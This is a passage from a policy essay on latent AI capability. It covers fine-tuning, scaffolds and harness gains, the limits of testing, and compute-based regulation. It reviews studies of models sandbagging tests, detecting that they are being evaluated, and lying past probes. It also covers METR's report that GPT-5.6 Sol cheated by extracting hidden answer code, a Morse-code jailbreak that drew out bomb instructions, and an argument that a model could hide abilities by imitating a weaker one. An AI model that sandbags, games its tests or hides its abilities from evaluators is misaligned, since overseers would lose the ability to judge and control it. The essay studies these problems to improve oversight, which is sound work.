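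compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the number of FLOP used to train the model, and C′ is the number developers would have needed to reach the improved score by pre-training alone. A gain of 5 means the improved model scores as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the computation. A gain of 1 means the technique made no difference.

One of their examples is Toolformer. Its developers took a model with about 6 billion weights and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP of training, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other programs. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the original run. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the gain on those questions was at least

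(3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 21.

One of Toolformer's programs was a translator, but its translations hardly improved, so the gain on that task was about 1.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for a range of techniques. Most had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and many had a gain above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training. The table gives some of their results.

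| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples that prompt the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on several reasoning tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that writes, tests and revises code | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on maths word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
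| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared science papers | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on harder maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough and come from models now several generations old. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best. A ratio can also be high because extra pre-training barely helps on a particular test, rather than because the technique helps a lot. One calculation, for the science fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

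More pre-training usually makes a model better at nearly everything, whereas giving it a calculator improves only its arithmetic. So a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model equivalent overall to one with 20 times the training. Gains from different techniques also don't simply multiply. If they did, five techniques with a gain of 5 each would be worth 3,125 times the training computation. When the developers of AlphaCode, a programming model, added six techniques in turn, the share of problems solved by a version with a billion weights rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, and the last technique added nothing. Davidson and colleagues put the combined gain at about 6.

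### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The science fine-tuning in the table was about the size of the hypothetical laboratory's three-week run. Google researchers took PaLM, a general-purpose model, and trained it further on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical symbols that ordinary text-cleaning removes. The training used 1,024 chips for 29 days. A version with 8 billion weights outperformed the original 540-billion-weight PaLM on hard maths problems. The model was still far from superintelligent, so a run's length and number of chips don't by themselves show how dangerous the resulting model is. The starting model and the training method matter at least as much.

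Reinforcement learning took little computation when developers first applied it to large language models. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make InstructGPT follow instructions better, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2 per cent as much computation as pre-training. Together with fine-tuning, it produced a gain of more than 3,900 in people's ratings of the answers, which the training aimed to improve, but no gain on many standard language tests. There is much less public information about current practice. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that results on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with computation remain largely unpublished.

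Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes a model use its existing ability more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in maths, programming and problems with images. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before the reinforcement learning than after it.

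Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Because the model already finds the right approach to A fairly often, training might raise its success rate on A to 90 per cent. The same training might reduce its success rate on B to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt would then rise from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only A.

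Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the models' working on some of the hardest problems. On one maths test, the original model had correctly answered 25 rarely solved questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the original models already had the trained models' methods and set an upper limit on what this kind of training could achieve. If that holds for a particular model, an authority could estimate the limit by having the original version make thousands of attempts and checking the answers.

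Making a model more reliable can still greatly expand what it achieves. If a project takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the project about 1 per cent of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, the model completes the project 82 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the finished projects would reasonably call that a new ability.

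*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the original model is an upper limit, claiming, as its title indicates, that training with a curriculum can take a model further. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and makes them harder as the model improves. This could help because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and the training allows 64, it will almost never earn a reward. If practice on easier problems raises its chance to 1 in 100, it has a 47 per cent chance of earning at least one reward in 64 attempts.

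Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time, and called for longer training and for tasks where a model interacts with an environment over many turns. The largest model in their main experiments had 32 billion weights. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always add ability, but weak evidence about what the largest companies can do with it now.

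They did find that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's answers. This is called distillation, and the last row of the table is an example. It could help a company with an old model, or a thief with a stolen one, catch up with the leaders. It is less useful to the company with the strongest model, which has no better one to learn from.

### More computation for each task

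A developer can often make up for a smaller model by letting it make more attempts at each problem. According to Davidson and colleagues' survey, a version of AlphaCode with 300 million weights beat one with 9 billion when the smaller version generated a million candidate programs per problem and the larger generated a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much computation to train.

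Saving computation in training can mean using much more of it to run the system. With the model that picked the best of 100 answers, a 6-billion-weight system beat one with 175 billion weights, but it used about 200 times as much computation per question as a single answer from the small model. A single answer from the large model takes about 29 times as much, so the improved small system used about seven times as much computation per question as the large one.

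If a model needs heavy computation to reach superhuman results, that matters little to someone who needs a dangerous answer once, but it limits what a company can do with the model. The cluster in the earlier calculation could run about 116,000 ordinary copies of the model it had trained, but only about 1,160 if each copy used 100 times as much computation.

Scaffolds usually combine extra computation with a way to use feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an abstract reasoning competition, identifies the "refinement loop" as the main theme of 2025. In such a loop, a system proposes a program to solve a task, receives feedback on how well it worked, and revises it. Competitors built some of these loops around commercial models, which did not require access to the weights.

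### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, the model's best score was 62.7 per cent in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in a second harness, the Provider Adapter. These two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the score at every setting and the total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

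| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

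The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to manage them through notes. These differences mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did much better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

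OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn, and gradually lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. This is a company's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support it.

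The two scores don't show that every model can be improved by a similar amount. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product, so Astra's higher score better reflects how the model performs for ordinary customers, and the lower one is partly due to a restriction in the test. The settings also suit these games unusually well, because a player has to remember what happened many moves ago. They would probably do little for a question that the model answers in a single reply. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

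Some of the publicity confused the effect of the harness with the effect of the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9 per cent, and news reports widely compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness. The new model therefore accounts for about 55 points of the difference, and the adapter for the other 37.

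A third experiment is more relevant to how quickly someone could find a new scaffold. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. The two engineers in the earlier example needed a week to write and test each scaffold design. A model that can write and test its own designs could shorten that search considerably, if it can recognise when a design works.

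All these results are large gains on particular tasks. None of the studies tested whether a modification had made a model superintelligent, and a rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent on puzzle games can't show whether it had.

### Models that speed up AI research

A finished model can help generate data for its own further training. In an early experiment in Davidson and colleagues' survey, models wrote programming puzzles and proposed solutions, and a computer checked which solutions worked. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions. This produced a gain of more than 22 on a programming test, using about 0.04 per cent as much computation as pre-training. However, the comparison was with models that had received no programming fine-tuning, and the method required a computer to be able to check every answer.

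AI companies now use their models much more widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff used to copy short pieces of code from early chatbots into their own files, while agents can now write and edit entire files. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that programming agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

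Surveys give higher figures but are less reliable. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

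A more direct test gave a less impressive result. Volunteers compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement takes about $2,500 of human work, so people could achieve about a 4 per cent improvement for $10,000. It stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

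Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether such help could make AI progress accelerate by itself. They ask what would happen if a company stopped adding staff and chips. Better models would still help it to find better training methods, which would produce better models. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one come faster, so the effect of the whole loop has to exceed 1:

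return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of better methods on AI > 1

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They set the return to research at 1, because training methods have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and chips have also roughly tripled. The effect of better methods on AI ability is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

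In February 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between then and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent, per point. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. In the earlier example of a system that improves itself in rounds, this would mean a *q* above 1, so each round would take longer than the last unless the company added staff or chips.

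But this conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study in which training methods became ten times as efficient each year. If that figure is right and the others stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. If researchers became only twice as productive, the gain per point was about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think AI's effect on research is probably growing.

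Even if AI research began to accelerate by itself, it might soon slow down again. Companies have to test ideas on computers, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computation for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A shortage of chips, data or human judgement could slow the rest of the work. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation falls to 55 per cent of what it was, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no computation, training would be only twice as efficient until somebody improved the other.

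Cunningham and colleagues consider rapid progress in a few fields more likely, at least at first, than rapid progress in everything. AI learns most easily where a computer can check its answers, as in programming and much of mathematics. A model could therefore become far better than people at making training more efficient and still not be superintelligent, because it would not greatly exceed them at nearly all cognitive tasks. But it might then discover a way for models to learn from little experience, which could quickly make them better at everything else.

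In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. OpenAI, which is building automated researchers, says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

### Why old weights gain new headroom

Better scaffolds, like newly published training methods, increase how much a stored model can be improved. Each stronger model released could also be used to teach it or to judge its answers more accurately. Some techniques build on earlier ones. Researchers first trained models to judge whether an answer was correct, and others later trained them to judge each step of the reasoning. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this second technique was worth a further gain of about 8.

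They expect such improvements to continue, though not for every technique. Taking a vote among many answers is probably close to its limit, because there may not be a much better way to choose from the same set. Other techniques, such as training models to use tools, have more room to improve. Larger models also often benefit more. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, so a technique that does little for today's open models might do much more for a larger one.

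Better methods would also reduce the effect of limits on chips. In the earlier example, an authority lengthened the three-week conversion to 210 days by allowing the laboratory to use only 100 of its 1,000 chips. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the conversion with 100 chips would take 70 days after one year and 23 days after two, which is close to the original three weeks.

How soon this would happen depends on how quickly training methods improve, and researchers have not agreed on that rate. The fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected is a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, which would restore the three-week conversion in one year. One study found that pre-training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Restoring the three-week conversion would take about two and a half years at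 the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one. These figures all describe training new models, so the rate for improving a finished one could be different. If new methods work well only with a lot of computation, as the pre-training study suggests, a strict limit on chips would stay effective for longer.

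## Latent capability and the limits of testing

An authority that cannot calculate how far a model is from superintelligence has to test the model. The tests have to cover what the model does in ordinary use, what it can do when skilled testers draw out its strongest performance, and what it could do after someone modifies it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative range of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability that a model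 possesses but does not exhibit is latent.

This definition excludes abilities that no prompt can elicit but a little fine-tuning could. A law on convertible systems has to include them, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. The wording on easy modification in S. 2938 may also miss some latent abilities, because a court might not accept that using a better prompt modifies the model.

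### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test computer without cheating can break into computers of that kind, but a model that fails may also have the ability, because the tester may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving buffer overflows, flaws that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. In the first published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of them. Other researchers then built a better scaffold, and the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

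Repeated failures on a test are only limited evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would still fail 100 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so 100 failures suggest a success rate below roughly 3 per cent. But even at 1 per cent, someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation applies only to the prompt and tools that the testers used.

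Tests can miss a capability because nobody tried the prompt that elicits it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after its release. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model may also gain abilities from tools that did not exist when it was tested, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out.

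### How testers elicit a capability

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could invent better ways to train AI. They would typically proceed as follows:

1. They choose tasks that stand in for the ability and have results they can check, such as making a small training run faster.
2. They ask the developer for a version that won't refuse the tasks. OpenAI, for example, gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.
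3. They try different instructions and add worked examples.
4. They build a scaffold with suitable tools, and allow more time and more attempts.
5. They read the failed attempts. If the model had a good idea but saved its answer in the wrong format, they fix the problem and run the task again.
6. They fine-tune the model on good solutions, or use reinforcement learning if a program can grade the results.

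Testers usually stop when further effort brings little improvement or they run out of time. They may not have found the model's limit by then, and Barnett and Thiergart write that there is no principled way to determine whether they have.

Testers fine-tune a model, even though this changes what they are supposed to measure, because a thief, a foreign government or the company's own engineers could do the same. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to fine-tuning and scaffolding its models in tests, and to matching the resources of the people who might misuse them. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75 per cent and asked for specifics, such as how much computation the company uses for fine-tuning.

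Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can assess the risk of misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. That is feasible against amateurs, but a state with stolen weights may have more money and experts than the testers do. If the danger is a system acting on its own, even a very good team may not be enough, because the system might use abilities that no human found.

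A team that spent $50,000 and two weeks would learn little about what someone could achieve with the earlier example's conversion budget of $20 million and 60 days. But testers can't safely spend the full budget, so they would have to use a small part of it, measure how quickly the model improved, and stop at a level agreed in advance.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To test whether fine-tuning reveals latent capability, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover full performance without it. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

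On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock performance on others, even some hidden behind a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no good solutions to train on but could recognise one.

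The results were worse when the examples were often wrong, however many the researchers used. This seriously limits a test of superintelligence, because no human can write a correct solution to a problem that is beyond all humans. Reinforcement learning could still help, but only where a program can check the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that this kind of elicitation doesn't measure what a model would gain from tools, scaffolds or very large fine-tuning runs. The three-week laboratory was planning a large run, so a few demonstrations might have revealed nothing about its effect.

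### The auditing game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or by its developer's design. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless given a password, and three were benign. Some models, including two of the benign ones, also had harmless quirks that might mislead the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

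A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Phase one | Phase two |
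|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on a hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for a benign model.

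The false alarms came partly from the auditors' expectations. Yew was a copy of a small, ordinary model, padded to look larger. The blue team could compare it with the original, which they knew to be benign, but they expected more of Yew and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reviewer noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9 per cent on a science test and suggested that the model had aimed for a middling score.

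Training on one correct solution was the blue team's most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team changed its mind about that model. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking task. The researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. But the same training also raised the science test score of Baobab, which was benign, by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect the model.

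These false alarms would matter less to a regulator looking for convertible systems than to an auditor checking whether a company cheated, who has to distinguish hidden abilities from newly taught ones. The regulator can count both, because anyone who holds the weights could carry out the same training. In Oak's case, the password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training probably did more than uncover a hidden ability.

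Taylor and colleagues caution that they cannot estimate general detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier practice game. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its chain of thought, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

It is still uncertain how often models sandbag without being told to. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models underperformed strategically. Taylor and colleagues note that such behaviour occurred in specially crafted scenarios.

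### Newer ways to detect underperformance

*Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a method that psychologists use to identify people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A person who gets only ten right almost certainly recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. The method failed on small language models told to underperform, because they tended to favour one position in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25 per cent if the correct answers are evenly spread, which is the score expected from guessing.

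Another method looks for an unlikely pattern of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests and estimated the difficulty of each question. The chance that a model with ability θ passes a question is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. If θ is 1 and *a* is 2, the model should pass an easy question (*b* = −1) 98 per cent of the time and a hard one (*b* = 3) only 2 per cent of the time. A model that repeatedly fails easy questions and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score looks normal.

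With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, this method caught at least 80 per cent of cases in which a prompt had changed a model's behaviour on only some questions. It did much worse when the prompt affected every question, because the model's answers then resembled those of a different but consistent model. An auditor can catch more of these cases by comparing the model with its earlier results, if there are any. The experiment measured whether models refused harmful requests, so the method still needs testing on capability.

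Researchers have also tried to detect lying from a model's internal activity, using small classifiers called probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, so random guessing would score 0.50. Two earlier detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe scored 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, which helped the judge.

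The detectors had done much better on models that were simply told to lie, so success on easy cases is a poor guide to harder ones. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in earlier research on one of the probes. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but after correction it caught 73 per cent. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly notes in a review that probes vary between models and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception.

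Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that better detectors will not remove the basic problem. Suppose an examiner tests people's colour vision with red and green cards. A person who can't tell red from green has to treat the two alike, and the examiner will notice. But a person who sees more shades than the examiner does can easily answer as if she saw only the examiner's shades. A test can therefore show that someone sees at least as well as the examiner, but it can't rule out that she sees better.

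Mahran makes the same argument for AI. An agent can't distinguish two inputs that it perceives identically, so its answers can't depend on the difference between them. If a model distinguishes every pair of inputs that its evaluator does, it could in principle pass every test the evaluator can grade while hiding any finer distinctions it makes. The evaluator could never detect an exact imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone.

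The proof assumes that the model can work out the disguise and carry it out perfectly, which may be beyond any real model. The auditors' success in catching Cedar doesn't contradict the proof, because they caught it by retraining it, and Mahran treats a retrained model as a different agent. He advises pushing the model harder and also improving the evaluator, for example by combining monitors that notice different things. Even that may not be enough if the model is more capable than every available evaluator.

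### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often do this, and warn that test results become unreliable if models behave differently when they detect a test. Their benchmark also measures how recognisable each test is, which could help a regulator discard the tests that models recognise most easily.

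A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews a study of 25 models, in which willingness to comply with requests differed between conditions by more than 1 per cent in only five. Models also appear to be more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of capability. A low capability score can therefore be informative even if the model recognised the test, although testers would have more reason to repeat the test in a more realistic setting. The UK institute has worked on realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research.

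### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make even a success hard to interpret. On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

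| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement. The lowest is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and the highest is almost seven working weeks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, several of its most informative long tasks had no data. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

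Part of the problem was that the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. They don't give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours, so they can't distinguish a model that can do seven weeks of work from one that can do a year's. If a statute banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule, illegal if cheating counted as success, and impossible to classify if the cheating attempts were left out. A law that relies on such a score has to specify how to count cheating and what happens when a model exceeds the test's range.

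METR still judged, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on the company's own data and on the trend continuing. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said OpenAI hadn't changed the post's conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

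METR took some comfort from how easy the misbehaviour was to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testing before release can't settle whether such a model really behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

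### What a flag and a pass are worth

As in the earlier example of 40 frontier models, most flagged models can be false alarms even when a test is fairly accurate, because convertible models are rare. In a larger invented example, companies submit 1,000 models, of which 2 per cent are convertible. A test catches 90 per cent of the convertible models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 convertible models and 49 of the 980 others. The probability that a flagged model is convertible is

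18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27 per cent.

A second test with the same error rates would flag about 16 of the 18 convertible models again and two or three of the 49 others, so a model flagged twice would have about an 87 per cent probability of being convertible. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the auditors in the sandbagging game had used two methods that both reacted to double negatives, the second would have added little.

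How reassuring a pass is depends on the test's detection rate. At 90 per cent, only two of the 933 models that pass are convertible, or about one in 470, compared with one in 50 before the test. If sandbagging or weak elicitation reduces the rate to 50 per cent, ten of the models that pass are convertible, or about one in 94. Nobody would know that the rate had fallen, because the regulator sees only that the models passed.

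In reality, the authority wouldn't know the 90 per cent figure either. To measure it, testers would need models they knew were convertible, and they could prove that only by converting them. They could practise on models with smaller hidden abilities, as Greenblatt's and Taylor's teams did, but detection rates on those models might not apply to a system close to superintelligence.

### Who should have to prove it

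If the authority had to prove that a model was convertible before it could act, it could not intervene against the three-week laboratory, because the decisive evidence was in the engineers' experiments and no outsider could have discovered it by questioning the model. The company also has the training records, earlier versions of the weights and the people who understand them, so it can investigate whether a model is convertible far more easily than the state can.

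If the company instead had to prove that its model was not convertible, it would almost certainly fail. Mahran concludes that any argument that relies only on behaviour to show that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. Requiring certainty would therefore be as broad as the earlier proposal to treat every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable.

A better rule would make the burden of proof depend on what the authority wants to do. Before training a large model further or releasing its weights, a company should have to make a reasoned case that the model isn't convertible within the legal budget. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Accordingly, the company would have to explain why its testers' fine-tuning was as good as a rival's would be and why it thinks the model was not sandbagging. It would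 also have to disclose its internal forecasts and give outside testers fine-tuning access. If its case were weak, the authority could keep the model under supervision. The state should still have to prove its case in full before imprisoning anyone, and a flag that is right 27 per cent of the time falls far short of that standard.

These duties would be expensive for a university or a small company. The law could exempt models far below the frontier, and let a small developer rely on published tests of a stronger model of the same type. The exemption would be safest for models that stay far below human level even when testers try hard to draw out their best performance, since a small error in the test wouldn't change the conclusion.

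A pass means that a particular team, with a stated budget and set of tools, did not get the model above a certain level by a certain date. The certificate should include all of those details. It should also expire, perhaps after six months, because new training methods and scaffolds can raise the level the same model can reach. The regulator should be able to withdraw it sooner if somebody publishes a method that greatly improves similar models.

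## Compute limits, precursor lists and inspections

No test can prove what a model could become, so some drafters instead regulate things officials can count or observe, such as the amount of arithmetic in a training run, the chips that perform it and the abilities a developer is trying to improve. The most detailed proposals are a draft treaty led by the United States and China and a British bill. Neither is in force, but the European Union and California already have laws that classify models by training computation.

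### Limits on training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the working rules use counts of floating-point operations (FLOP) instead.

| Type of training | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
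| Any | Above 10²² FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

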